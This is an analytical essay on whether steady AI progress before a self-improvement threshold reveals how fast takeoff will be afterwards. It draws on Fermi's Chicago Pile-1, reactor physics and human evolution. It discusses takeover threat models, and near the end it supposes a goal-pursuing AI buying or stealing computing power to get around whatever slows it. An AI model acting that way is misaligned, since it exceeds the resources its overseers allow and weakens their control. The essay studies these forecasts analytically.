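# Does AI progress before a criticality threshold tell us how fast takeoff will be after it?

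## What is the argument, and who makes it?

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is much quicker than the human-driven progress before it. Nobody has yet seen a complete takeoff, and expectations about its length differ enormously. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution, that would last decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

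The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which is then better at developing AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, though he gave no timescale in this passage. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit that condition, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, restores it.

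The expected speed of takeoff matters because it determines how much preparation people can leave until later. Alexander explains that in a slow takeoff, people would see that something enormous was happening while they still had time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments. In a fast one, the conventional view might still be that transformative AI was thirty years away just before it arrived, and its builders would need to have safety techniques ready in advance, without any trial and error. Even a takeoff lasting a few years would be uncomfortable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers a century of technological progress compressed into that time, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in rapid succession.

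### The premises

One obvious piece of evidence against a fast takeoff is the record. AI has improved for decades, and for most of that time people could follow the improvement and plot it on graphs. Those who expect an explosion have a standing reply, which comes to this:

1. People have driven AI progress so far. Human researchers find the improvements, so the pace depends on how fast humans work and how much they spend.
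2. Past some threshold of ability, AI drives the progress, because each improvement helps AI to make further ones.
3. Human-driven and AI-driven progress obey different laws.
4. So observers can infer little about AI-driven progress from the record of human-driven progress.

The claim that people drive AI progress needed no defence in 2008, but it needs some now, because AI has begun to contribute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, starts from the observation that AI increasingly helps with AI research. If AI already does part of the work, the periods before and after the threshold overlap, and researchers can study some of the mechanisms of the later period today.

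The criticality threshold is the point past which each AI improvement leads to enough further improvement for the process to sustain itself. The term comes from nuclear physics. In a nuclear pile, the earliest kind of reactor, the multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the last. Chain reactions die out if k is below 1 (subcritical) and grow if it is above 1 (supercritical). In the AI analogy, k is the number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. Proponents disagree about which ability would push k above 1.

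To explain why the laws would change, Alexander retells a partly imagined argument between Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling took human engineers about eighteen months, but on this view that time depended on who was doing the engineering. Minds that ran a million times as fast as a human brain would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange to expect them to take eighteen months over the next generation of chips. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives about 47 seconds, although Alexander adds that at that speed other inputs would limit the pace.

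AI progress could follow different laws before and after the threshold, and the two periods could still have quantities in common, such as how hard the next improvement is to find. Measuring those quantities before the threshold would tell us something about what happens after it, so a change in laws is a weaker reason than it seems for thinking that early progress tells us little about takeoff. Much of the disagreement is about whether such quantities exist and whether anyone can measure them in time.

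### Little information about what?

Early progress might not reveal whether a criticality threshold exists, where it lies, or how fast AI improves beyond it. Someone could be sure that a threshold exists without knowing whether it is one year away or thirty, or know exactly where it is without knowing whether the takeoff after it would take days or decades.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) sketches three scenarios in which growth sustains itself once k exceeds 1, but its speed depends on how far k exceeds 1 and how quickly gains are reinvested. In the "intelligence fizzle", k stays below 1. Most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only log(w). Reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon converges. In the "intelligence combustion",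 k is just above 1, where Yudkowsky places the world economy for many decades past. AIs take over a growing share of mental work, and growth quickens continuously until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, a figure Yudkowsky takes from Hanson. People still have some chance to react. The "intelligence explosion" requires k well above 1 and quick reinvestment, with an AI rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

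Speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this quantity as neglected. If k is 2 and the loop takes a year, ability (on whatever scale it is measured) doubles every year. If k is only 1.1 but the loop takes a week, ability doubles in a little over seven weeks. So even if we know that k has passed 1, we know very little about how fast ability will grow in calendar time.

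Whether an observation bears on any of these questions depends on how strongly each side predicted it. Call the record of steady progress E. Bayes's rule then gives

odds of fast takeoff after seeing E = odds before × P(E | fast) / P(E | gradual)

where P(E | fast) is the probability of seeing that record if takeoff is going to be fast. If both hypotheses predicted the record equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Only then is the evidence uninformative. Suppose a person starts at even odds and thinks steady progress was 90% likely on the gradual view and 60% likely on the fast one. The ratio is two thirds, and the probability of a fast takeoff falls from 50% to 40%.

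An example of a smooth run-up followed by a runaway shows only that steady progress can precede a fast takeoff. To dismiss the record of steady progress as evidence, one has to show that such a record is about equally likely whether takeoff will be fast or slow, which supporters of the argument tend not to do. If it is about equally likely, the record doesn't support a fast takeoff either, so the case for one has to rest on other grounds.

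The answer can also differ between the three questions. Each level of ability that AI passes without running away is evidence against the hypotheses that put the threshold at or below that level, at least if a runaway would quickly become apparent. Steady progress could therefore narrow down where the threshold is without being evidence of how fast AI would progress beyond it.

### From the nuclear pile to the task-length curve

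Yudkowsky had worked out most of the argument by 2006, when he drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He observed that people doubt the intelligence explosion because AI has a reputation as a slow field. In reply, he pointed out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms in 1933, nine years before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky wrote that confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of a finished AI is like confusing the speed of physics research with the speed of nuclear reactions. Physicists took years to build the first pile, adding material slowly and steadily, but once it ran, the reactions inside it happened on the timescale of neutrons. He added that a self-improvement that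 triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average differs greatly from one that triggers 1.0006.

The chapter assumes that very large jumps in intelligence are possible, partly because Yudkowsky thought them likely and partly because he considered the assumption cautious for safety planning. Caution is a good reason to prepare for a jump, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008), written during the debate with Hanson, retold the story of the uranium pile, but this time called the analogy to self-improving AI inexact. It argued that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so an AI would not follow the pile's smooth, calculable exponential. One could still ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was, looking at its growth very broadly.

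A reader, Tyrrell, objected in the comments that the story supported Hanson's side instead. Tyrrell argued that Fermi had used a powerful theory to predict when the pile would go critical, and that in the debate Hanson had offered a model with a prediction, while Yudkowsky had replied with general warnings about surprises without showing where the model failed. Another reader answered that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events and had no mechanism like Fermi's, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either and that the story showed only that his view was plausible. That seems a fair assessment of what the story can show by itself.

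*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence an AI gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. It starts with Fermi's nuclear pile as a simple case, and a footnote disclaims any argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. Yudkowsky does use the pile to warn that the experiment could have ended in disaster if Fermi had trusted neutron intensity to keep behaving as before. But the report also treats history as evidence, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, and it invites theorists to write down curves of investment and return that the historical record could falsify. Yudkowsky rejects extending a curve without a theory of what produces it. Fermi could predict when neutron intensity in his pile would stop levelling off. Yudkowsky thought people understood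 too little about cognitive algorithms to predict when AI growth would do the same, though they might hope to learn whether it would.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) shifted the emphasis from the speed of AI improvement to the size of its effects. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, had argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will already transform the world. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would transform the world. When he considered whether an almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one, he answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." On his account, an AI with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, added only a little to existing AI technology but still broke the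 trend in playing strength.

There are two arguments that early AI progress is a poor guide to how fast takeoff will be, and they are easily confused. The first is that the law of progress changes when AI starts to improve AI. The second is that AI's effect on the world can jump even if its ability keeps growing at the same rate. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Someone with the right measure of ability could have extrapolated this growth quite successfully and been wrong only about its effects on the world. So only the first argument gives a reason to distrust extrapolations of ability itself.

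In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described his main expectation, with some exaggeration, as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He expected years of ordinary growth before the threshold because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep the world economy on its trend until an AI could bypass them. Christiano had proposed a test of their disagreement, which was whether there would be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that there would not. A four-year doubling with no takeoff under way would therefore be strong evidence against him, so some early evidence is informative even on his view.

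Yudkowsky's most direct reply to present-day trend lines is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In the supplement, MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably." It discusses the best-known smooth curve in the field, from the evaluation organisation METR, which tracks how long a task AIs can complete and has found roughly exponential growth over several years. MIRI argues that this trend does not necessarily mean progress will be slow and predictable. A little more uranium moves the neutron multiplication factor, k, smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the outcome changes completely even though the mechanism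 stays the same. MIRI calls this a threshold effect. Even without one, exponential growth leaves little time to respond. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to become visible in a dish, then cover it within hours.

So far, the argument shows only that gradual progress before a threshold is compatible with fast takeoff after it. The supplement's "Probably" rests chiefly on the gap that opened between humans and chimpanzees after modest changes to the brain, and on the observation that feedback loops, such as AIs building smarter AIs, commonly produce threshold effects. The supplement leaves open where the threshold lies. A model three or four times larger might be enough to cross it, or crossing it might take a new architecture and a decade of science. Since nobody knows what carried human ancestors across, nobody can look at a current AI and say how near it is. One of MIRI's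 own notes slightly weakens the suggestion that a larger model might be enough. It estimates that AI models became about a thousand times larger in four years, which amounts to six successive triplings, none of which set off a takeoff.

Other recent writers discuss the threshold without this agnosticism. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes AIs as "inching ever-closer to a critical threshold", which assumes that someone can judge how far away it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) argues that the feedback loop might produce an explosion under certain conditions, and that the most extreme kind, growth towards a vertical asymptote, is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest.

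Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to this argument, according to MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares think rapid recursive self-improvement is fairly likely, but their argument doesn't depend on it. The possibility of a threshold adds urgency, because people who wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task may find that almost no time remains. Proof that takeoff will be gradual would weaken that reason for haste, but it would not refute the rest of their case.

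## What can be learned from a nuclear pile before it goes critical?

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus sometimes splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. This is called fission. Some of the new neutrons split other nuclei, some are absorbed without causing a split, and some escape the pile. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another.

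k depends on the pile's materials and on its size. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them likelier to cause fission, but impurities in the graphite absorb them. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so stacking more bricks raises k. There is a ceiling, because even an infinitely large pile, from which no neutron could escape, would still lose some to absorption. If k is below 1 for an infinite pile, then no pile of those materials can ever go critical.

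Physicists could find out whether a threshold existed before anyone built a pile close to it. Fermi's team built small piles, put neutron sources near the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. They used this to calculate the multiplication factor, k, for an infinite pile. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that they got 1.07 for an arrangement with uranium metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for two with uranium oxide. All three were above 1, so a big enough pile would go critical. ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*, an account drawn from participants, says that by July 1942 the work on subcritical piles had gone far enough for the team to choose a design.

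### Chicago Pile-1

The team built Chicago Pile-1 in October and November 1942, in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium or uranium oxide in every other layer. To hold k down, they slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. Any one strip could keep the finished pile subcritical. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57, and the team stopped at 57.

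On 2 December, Fermi's team pulled the last cadmium rod out six inches at a time. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off at a higher value. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those 14 doublings multiplied the level by about 16,000, the figure given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

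Someone who watched only the recording pen that afternoon, and didn't know how a pile works, would have seen the level settle again and again, and would naturally have predicted that it would settle the next time too. The last step looked much like the others, since it meant pulling the same rod a little further.

### The neutron level below the threshold

A subcritical pile is not quite dead. Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, so the pile always has a weak, steady supply of neutrons, and each of them starts a short chain. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the pile contains those S neutrons, plus kS from the generation before, plus k²S from the one before that, and so on. When k is below 1, the sum is finite:

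level = S + kS + k²S + … = S / (1 − k)

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training text for reactor staff, gives an example with a source of 100 neutrons per generation and a k of 0.6. The total rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and settles at 250 by the eleventh generation. With the same source, the total would settle at 10 times the source if k were 0.90, 100 times if it were 0.99, and 1,000 times if it were 0.999.

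The same increase in k has a larger effect the closer k is to 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the neutron level by ten, and a further 0.009 multiplies it by ten again. The level also takes longer to settle, because each chain lasts for more generations. At 0.999 the pile is still subcritical, and the chain reaction would die out if someone could remove the neutron source, but at 1.001 the neutrons multiply without the source until something else stops them.

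As a pile approaches criticality, equal additions of uranium raise its output by larger and larger amounts, which gives an observer some reason to suspect that a threshold is near. But it is hard to tell from the output level alone where the threshold is. The U.S. Department of Energy advises reactor operators against plotting the level during a start-up, because it rises toward infinity and no particular value marks the critical point.

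### Predicting the critical layer

The remedy is to plot the inverse of the level. If the level is S / (1 − k), then S divided by the level is 1 − k, which falls to zero exactly when the pile goes critical. Operators can therefore easily estimate the critical point by extending a line through their measurements to zero. They rarely know the strength of the source, S, so they divide the starting count by the current count, which cancels S out as long as it stays constant.

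In the handbook's example, an operator withdraws a control rod two inches at a time, and the count rises from 50 per second to 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500. The initial count divided by the current count falls from 1 to 0.909, 0.746, 0.581, 0.417, 0.260 and 0.100. A line through these points reaches zero at about 13 inches, an inch beyond the last reading. The method can go wrong early on, since a line through the first two points alone would put the critical position at 22 inches, which is dangerously far out. Once the rod is out six inches, less than halfway to the critical position, a line through the latest two points already reaches zero at about 13 inches.

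Fermi's team did the same thing with a growing pile. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. Even if k for an infinite pile had been exactly 1, the activity at the centre would have grown with the square of the pile's radius, so they corrected for size by dividing R² by the activity, A. A result falling towards zero meant that adding bricks would eventually make the pile critical, while a constant result would have meant that it never would.

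The table shows some of the readings from *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952). The last column gives the point where R²/A would reach zero on a straight line through that row and the one above it.

| Layers built | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Critical layer implied by the last two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
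| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 57 | no finite value | – | – |

By layer 29, about halfway up the pile, the readings showed that there was a threshold. Activity had risen from 42 at layer 15 to 221, but it would have reached only about 130 if k for an infinite pile had been exactly 1. The readings also gave a rough estimate of where the threshold was, which was seven layers too low and so erred on the safe side. By layer 54, the estimate was right to within one layer.

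Someone who had the same readings but only extended the trend in activity would have made a forecast that looked cautious and scientific but was much too low. Activity grew by about 12.5% per layer between layers 36 and 45. At that rate, it would have reached about 5,600 at layer 57, but it was already 12,400 at layer 54. The other forecaster did better with the same data by knowing which quantity to extrapolate.

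The theory was less precise than the story of Fermi's prediction suggests. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates, because the experiments on small piles had put k too low. Fermi estimated that the error was 0.003 or 0.004, which is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1. The experiments on small piles had established that a threshold existed, but the builders could not have used them to work out at which layer to stop. For that, they needed measurements of the pile itself as it neared the threshold.

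Those measurements also depend on an instrument that can detect the neutrons while there are still few of them. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that without a strong enough neutron source, an operator could pull the rods past the critical point without noticing, because the neutron level would still be too low to detect. By the time the instruments detected it, the level might already be rising uncontrollably. A record that shows nothing unusual is therefore reassuring only if the instruments would have detected an approach to the threshold.

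### Prompt and delayed neutrons

None of this shows how fast the neutrons will multiply after the threshold, because the formula S / (1 − k) does not include time. Two piles with the same source and the same k settle at the same neutron level, even if a generation takes a thousand times as long in one as in the other.

Beyond the threshold, the generation time matters enormously. While k is only slightly above 1, a good approximation is

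doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation time / (k − 1)

A pile with a k of 1.0006 takes about 1,150 generations to double its neutrons. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come straight out of the splitting nucleus. Yudkowsky calculates that if all of them were prompt, the number of neutrons in this pile would double every tenth of a second, which implies a generation time of roughly a ten-thousandth of a second.

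But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are "delayed", meaning they are released when fragments of the split nucleus decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* gives their average delay as 12.5 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, that adds about 0.08 seconds (0.65% of 12.5), which makes the average generation around eight hundred times as long as it would be without them. At 0.08 seconds each, 1,150 generations give a doubling time of about a minute and a half.

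The records of the actual run roughly agree with this. Fermi reported that with all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled about every minute. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which may be the origin of the familiar two-minute doubling time. If the term means the time the level takes to grow 2.7-fold, as it often does in physics, the doubling time would be about 1.4 minutes. The 28 minutes are a little uncertain too, because Argonne National Laboratory says the team achieved the reaction at 3:53 p.m., when on Yudkowsky's account they were shutting it down. The 16,000-fold increase is therefore quite uncertain, since doubling every minute for 28 minutes would have multiplied the level by about 270 million. Either way, the doubling took a minute or two rather than a tenth of a second, so people had time to react.

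They had time because the pile could not sustain itself on prompt neutrons alone. Counting only those, k was 0.9946. The reaction was critical only with the help of delayed neutrons, and their delay limited how fast it could grow. If k had been about 0.006 higher, the prompt neutrons would have been enough by themselves, a condition engineers call prompt critical, and that limit would have disappeared. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a prompt critical reactor could increase its power by several thousand percent in less than a second.

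The growth rate can therefore change a thousandfold while k changes by barely half a percent. The same physical laws apply throughout that range. According to the handbook, neutrons do not behave dramatically differently at prompt criticality, and the growth rate changes in a regular way on either side of it. Someone could understand the mechanism, correctly predict that the threshold is near and know k to within one percent, and still not know whether the doubling time will be a minute or a tenth of a second.

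Fermi's team knew about the delay in the release of some neutrons because physicists had measured it separately. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* quotes a report dated 15 May 1942 in which Snell, Nedzel and Ibser described their experiments. They used a beam from the university's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to produce neutrons, and measured how many delayed neutrons the uranium gave off and how quickly these died away. So more than six months before anyone had seen a self-sustaining reaction, physicists had the main number they needed to calculate how fast one would grow.

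The subcritical pile could partly have given them that number. Fermi noted that the neutron level took a long time to settle when k was just below 1. With one of the control strips a centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. By timing such delays, an observer could have learned that something in the pile was slow. But the slowness came from the delayed neutrons, and someone who extrapolated from it without knowing the cause would have expected slow growth past the threshold. They would have been correct at a k of 1.0006 and disastrously wrong at 1.007.

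The team's margin was modest. If each further layer had added as much to k as the last one did, about ten more would have made the pile prompt critical with all the cadmium out. The most cautious estimates had called for nearly twenty more layers. The team was safe because they measured as they went and kept the cadmium in.

### The pile and the bomb

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, distinguishes two kinds of abruptness that are easy to confuse. One is the behaviour of a single pile, which does little as people add material and then, past the critical point, reacts much faster than they assembled it. The other is the jump in technology when the same physics produced nuclear weapons. Up to 1940, no one had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT. Five years later the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by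 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful.

On Grace's account, explosive power jumped because weapon designers switched from chemical to nuclear energy, and nothing in nature falls between the two. Chain reactions cannot explain the jump, because older explosives used them too. Grace also considers whether the need for a critical mass might have prevented a series of weaker nuclear weapons that would otherwise have filled the gap. The dates rule this out as an explanation, because physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if weapons had improved steadily over those years, they would have made progress that would have taken about a thousand years at the historical rate.

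Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy. Anyone who expects one, such as a new kind of algorithm far more powerful than anything before it, would need separate evidence. Only the pile is analogous to recursive self-improvement. So the vividness of the atomic bomb should not make a fast takeoff seem more likely, and the pile gives no reason to expect 4,500-fold jumps in what a technology can do.

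### What the comparison leaves open

In the 2013 footnote where he says he is not arguing by analogy, Yudkowsky describes the pile as a simple process on the way to a more complicated one. He thought nobody understood AI the way Fermi understood neutrons, and in particular that nobody knew how hard it is to make an AI better at solving problems, whether by adding resources or by improving its algorithms. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* makes the same point about current AI and treats it as a reason for alarm. In an imagined dialogue, one character sees no reason to worry while scientists still disagree about where the threshold is, and the other replies that their disagreement is a reason to stop adding bricks to the pile.

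This is a good reply to anyone who takes AI's steady progress so far as proof that takeoff will be slow. Without a theory, we are like the person watching the recording pen. But without a theory we can't be confident of a fast takeoff either. Fermi's team had shown with small piles that k could exceed 1, but nobody has shown the equivalent for AI, and an observer without a theory cannot tell a pile that is about to go critical from one whose materials will never allow it. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that further research might conclude that self-modifying AIs should not be expected to improve explosively.

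This also means that early evidence is a poor guide because of what observers don't yet know, which could change. To use the inverse plot, one only has to know that the neutron level is the source divided by 1 − k, that k rises smoothly as material is added, and that the source is steady. In AI research, the source would be the human researchers. If each improvement led to k further improvements through the AI's own contribution, total progress would be 1/(1 − k) times what the humans supplied, so a k of 0.5 would double it. In principle, people could watch k rise well before the threshold, and some researchers have begun trying to measure the feedback.

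The obstacles are practical, though they may be severe. Uranium supplies stray neutrons at a constant rate, whereas AI companies keep hiring people and buying computers, so total progress can speed up because the source has grown, even if k hasn't changed. AI improvements are also harder to count than neutrons because there is no agreed unit for them. The generation time is uncertain too, since an improved program might be ready within hours while a new chip factory takes years.

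The value of k could also change once the process is under way. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that Fermi could have been wrong about this. If a 16,000-fold increase in neutrons had set off some unknown effect that raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02, nobody could have put the cadmium back in time. Nuclear physicists met a surprise of this general kind in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. The explosion was three times as powerful as they had expected because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert reacted. Fermi limited the risk by running his pile at very low power. On the first day, by his own account, it reached about half a watt before the automatic safety rods went in.

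A more specific reason to expect k to change with AI is that an AI that pursues goals may look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, for instance by buying or stealing more computing power. Uranium bricks, as Yudkowsky points out, don't push a cadmium rod back out of the pile. The AI's k would then depend partly on what it chose to do, and a value that researchers had measured below the threshold might be too low above it. The measured value could also be too high, if the easy improvements ran out.

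## What does the step from apes to humans show about thresholds?

People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite human evolution as evidence that intelligence has a threshold, since the nuclear pile provides none. Human and chimpanzee brains share their main parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and MIRI points out that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain how they reached the moon. The wiring differs in some ways and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but otherwise the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times as large. They grew gradually, yet within a few million years the two species differed enormously in what they could do. MIRI concludes that if this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AIs.

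Someone who had followed the growth of hominid brains would have had little reason to expect spacecraft. MIRI imagines an observer who is bored by early hominids making fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon.

Even in hindsight, it is unclear what caused the step from apes to humans. DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape 75000 Years Ago?* quotes the philosopher Joseph Heath, who lists four human capabilities: superior intelligence, grammatical language, cooperation among large groups of unrelated people, and culture that improves cumulatively. Heath writes that "we really don't know how any of these capabilities evolved".

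The lesson for AI depends on what caused the jump from apes to humans. If a slightly better brain was enough by itself, a slightly better AI might make a similar jump. If the better brain mattered mainly because it let people build on what earlier generations had learned, the jump came from accumulated knowledge, which today's AI models already draw on.

### Is the human brain just a larger ape brain?

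Neuron counts support the claim about size. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues dissolved the brains of four men into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. They estimated an average of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. This is close to what one would expect for a primate with a brain as heavy as ours. In other primates the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain size, and that rule predicts about 93 billion for humans. The same rule predicts about 28 billion for a chimpanzee, a third as many, though this is an estimate and not a count.

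Human and chimpanzee brains differ more in their chemistry. The Scientist's *Brains vs. Biceps?* describes a study of 10,000 metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use, in tissue from humans and other primates. The metabolite profile of the human prefrontal cortex appeared to have evolved four times as fast as the chimpanzee's since the two lineages split six million years ago. This suggests that evolution changed more than the brain's size. However, the profile of human muscle had changed more than eight times as fast as that of chimpanzee muscle, and humans are weaker than chimpanzees, so rapid chemical change is poor evidence of better performance.

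Yudkowsky gave brain size less weight in 2013 than MIRI did in 2025. He wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees "tells us very little", because most of the differences between the two are almost certainly in the algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if hominids had only needed bigger brains, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans would probably have taken much less time. On this reasoning, the human case is weak support for MIRI's suggestion that making an AI model three or four times larger might be enough to cross a threshold.

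Yudkowsky still thought brain growth was informative about the returns on intelligence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor a smaller brain that saved the energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. Brains also grew only fourfold, which would not have been enough if every step in ability required exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against one common reason for expecting self-improvement to fizzle out, but acknowledged that it gives almost no numerical information about the returns.

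He made a similar argument about time. If brains became harder to improve as they got better, improvement should have slowed, but he read the record of tools, throat shapes and brain sizes as showing steady or slightly accelerating progress. Other species should also have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for instance, should have reached a simple protolanguage while hominids were stuck on the harder step to full grammar.

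One could object that selection for intelligence grew much stronger during hominid evolution and hid the increasing difficulty. Yudkowsky's answer comes from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and needs about

2 ln(N) / s generations

to do so. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were only 0.3%, the probability would be 0.6% and the spread would take almost 9,000 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so if each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

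The argument's weakest step is the inference from fitness to ability. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have given outsized rewards to people who were only slightly cleverer than their rivals, in which case strong selection would be compatible with shrinking gains in ability. He also notes that any argument of this kind is biased because no one is around to study the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Even if he is right, steady returns up to the human level are only a reason to think that k won't fall sharply as AI improves. Evidence for a sudden change at a threshold has to come from somewhere else.

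### Apes, toddlers and culture

Humans don't seem to have better brains than apes for every purpose. If they did, young children should beat apes at most things even before they have learned much from other people. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68% and the orangutans about 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the children scored about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%.

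The comparison is somewhat unfair in both directions, because the apes were older than the children but had to learn from members of another species. Toddlers also have most of their development ahead of them, so a tie at age two and a half doesn't rule out a large gap between adults. Still, we would expect this pattern if the early human advantage lies mainly in learning from others.

Chimpanzees are capable toolmakers. An essay in Inference describes one, Fotaiu, who bit a fern stalk down to about fifty centimetres, stripped off the leaves and swivelled it in a pond to gather algae. But chimpanzees seem to lack cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the techniques it inherits. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of human inventiveness to this process. Henrich (2009) argues that inventions come from recombinations and lucky errors, without needing revolutionary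 insights, so larger and better connected populations invent more, even if nobody in them is any cleverer.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that the large gain in human abilities has come gradually since the first humans appeared, rather than shortly after the split from the chimpanzee lineage. It sped up in recent centuries with the growth of science and mathematics. Early humans presumably could have learned mathematics roughly as well as people can now, but nobody could teach them.

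Culture may also have had a threshold. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) individuals before someone gets it wrong. That is ten individuals at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. The same formula applies to neutrons in a subcritical pile, with k in place of p. If each individual passes the skill on to more than one other on average, the skill can spread faster than mistakes destroy it.

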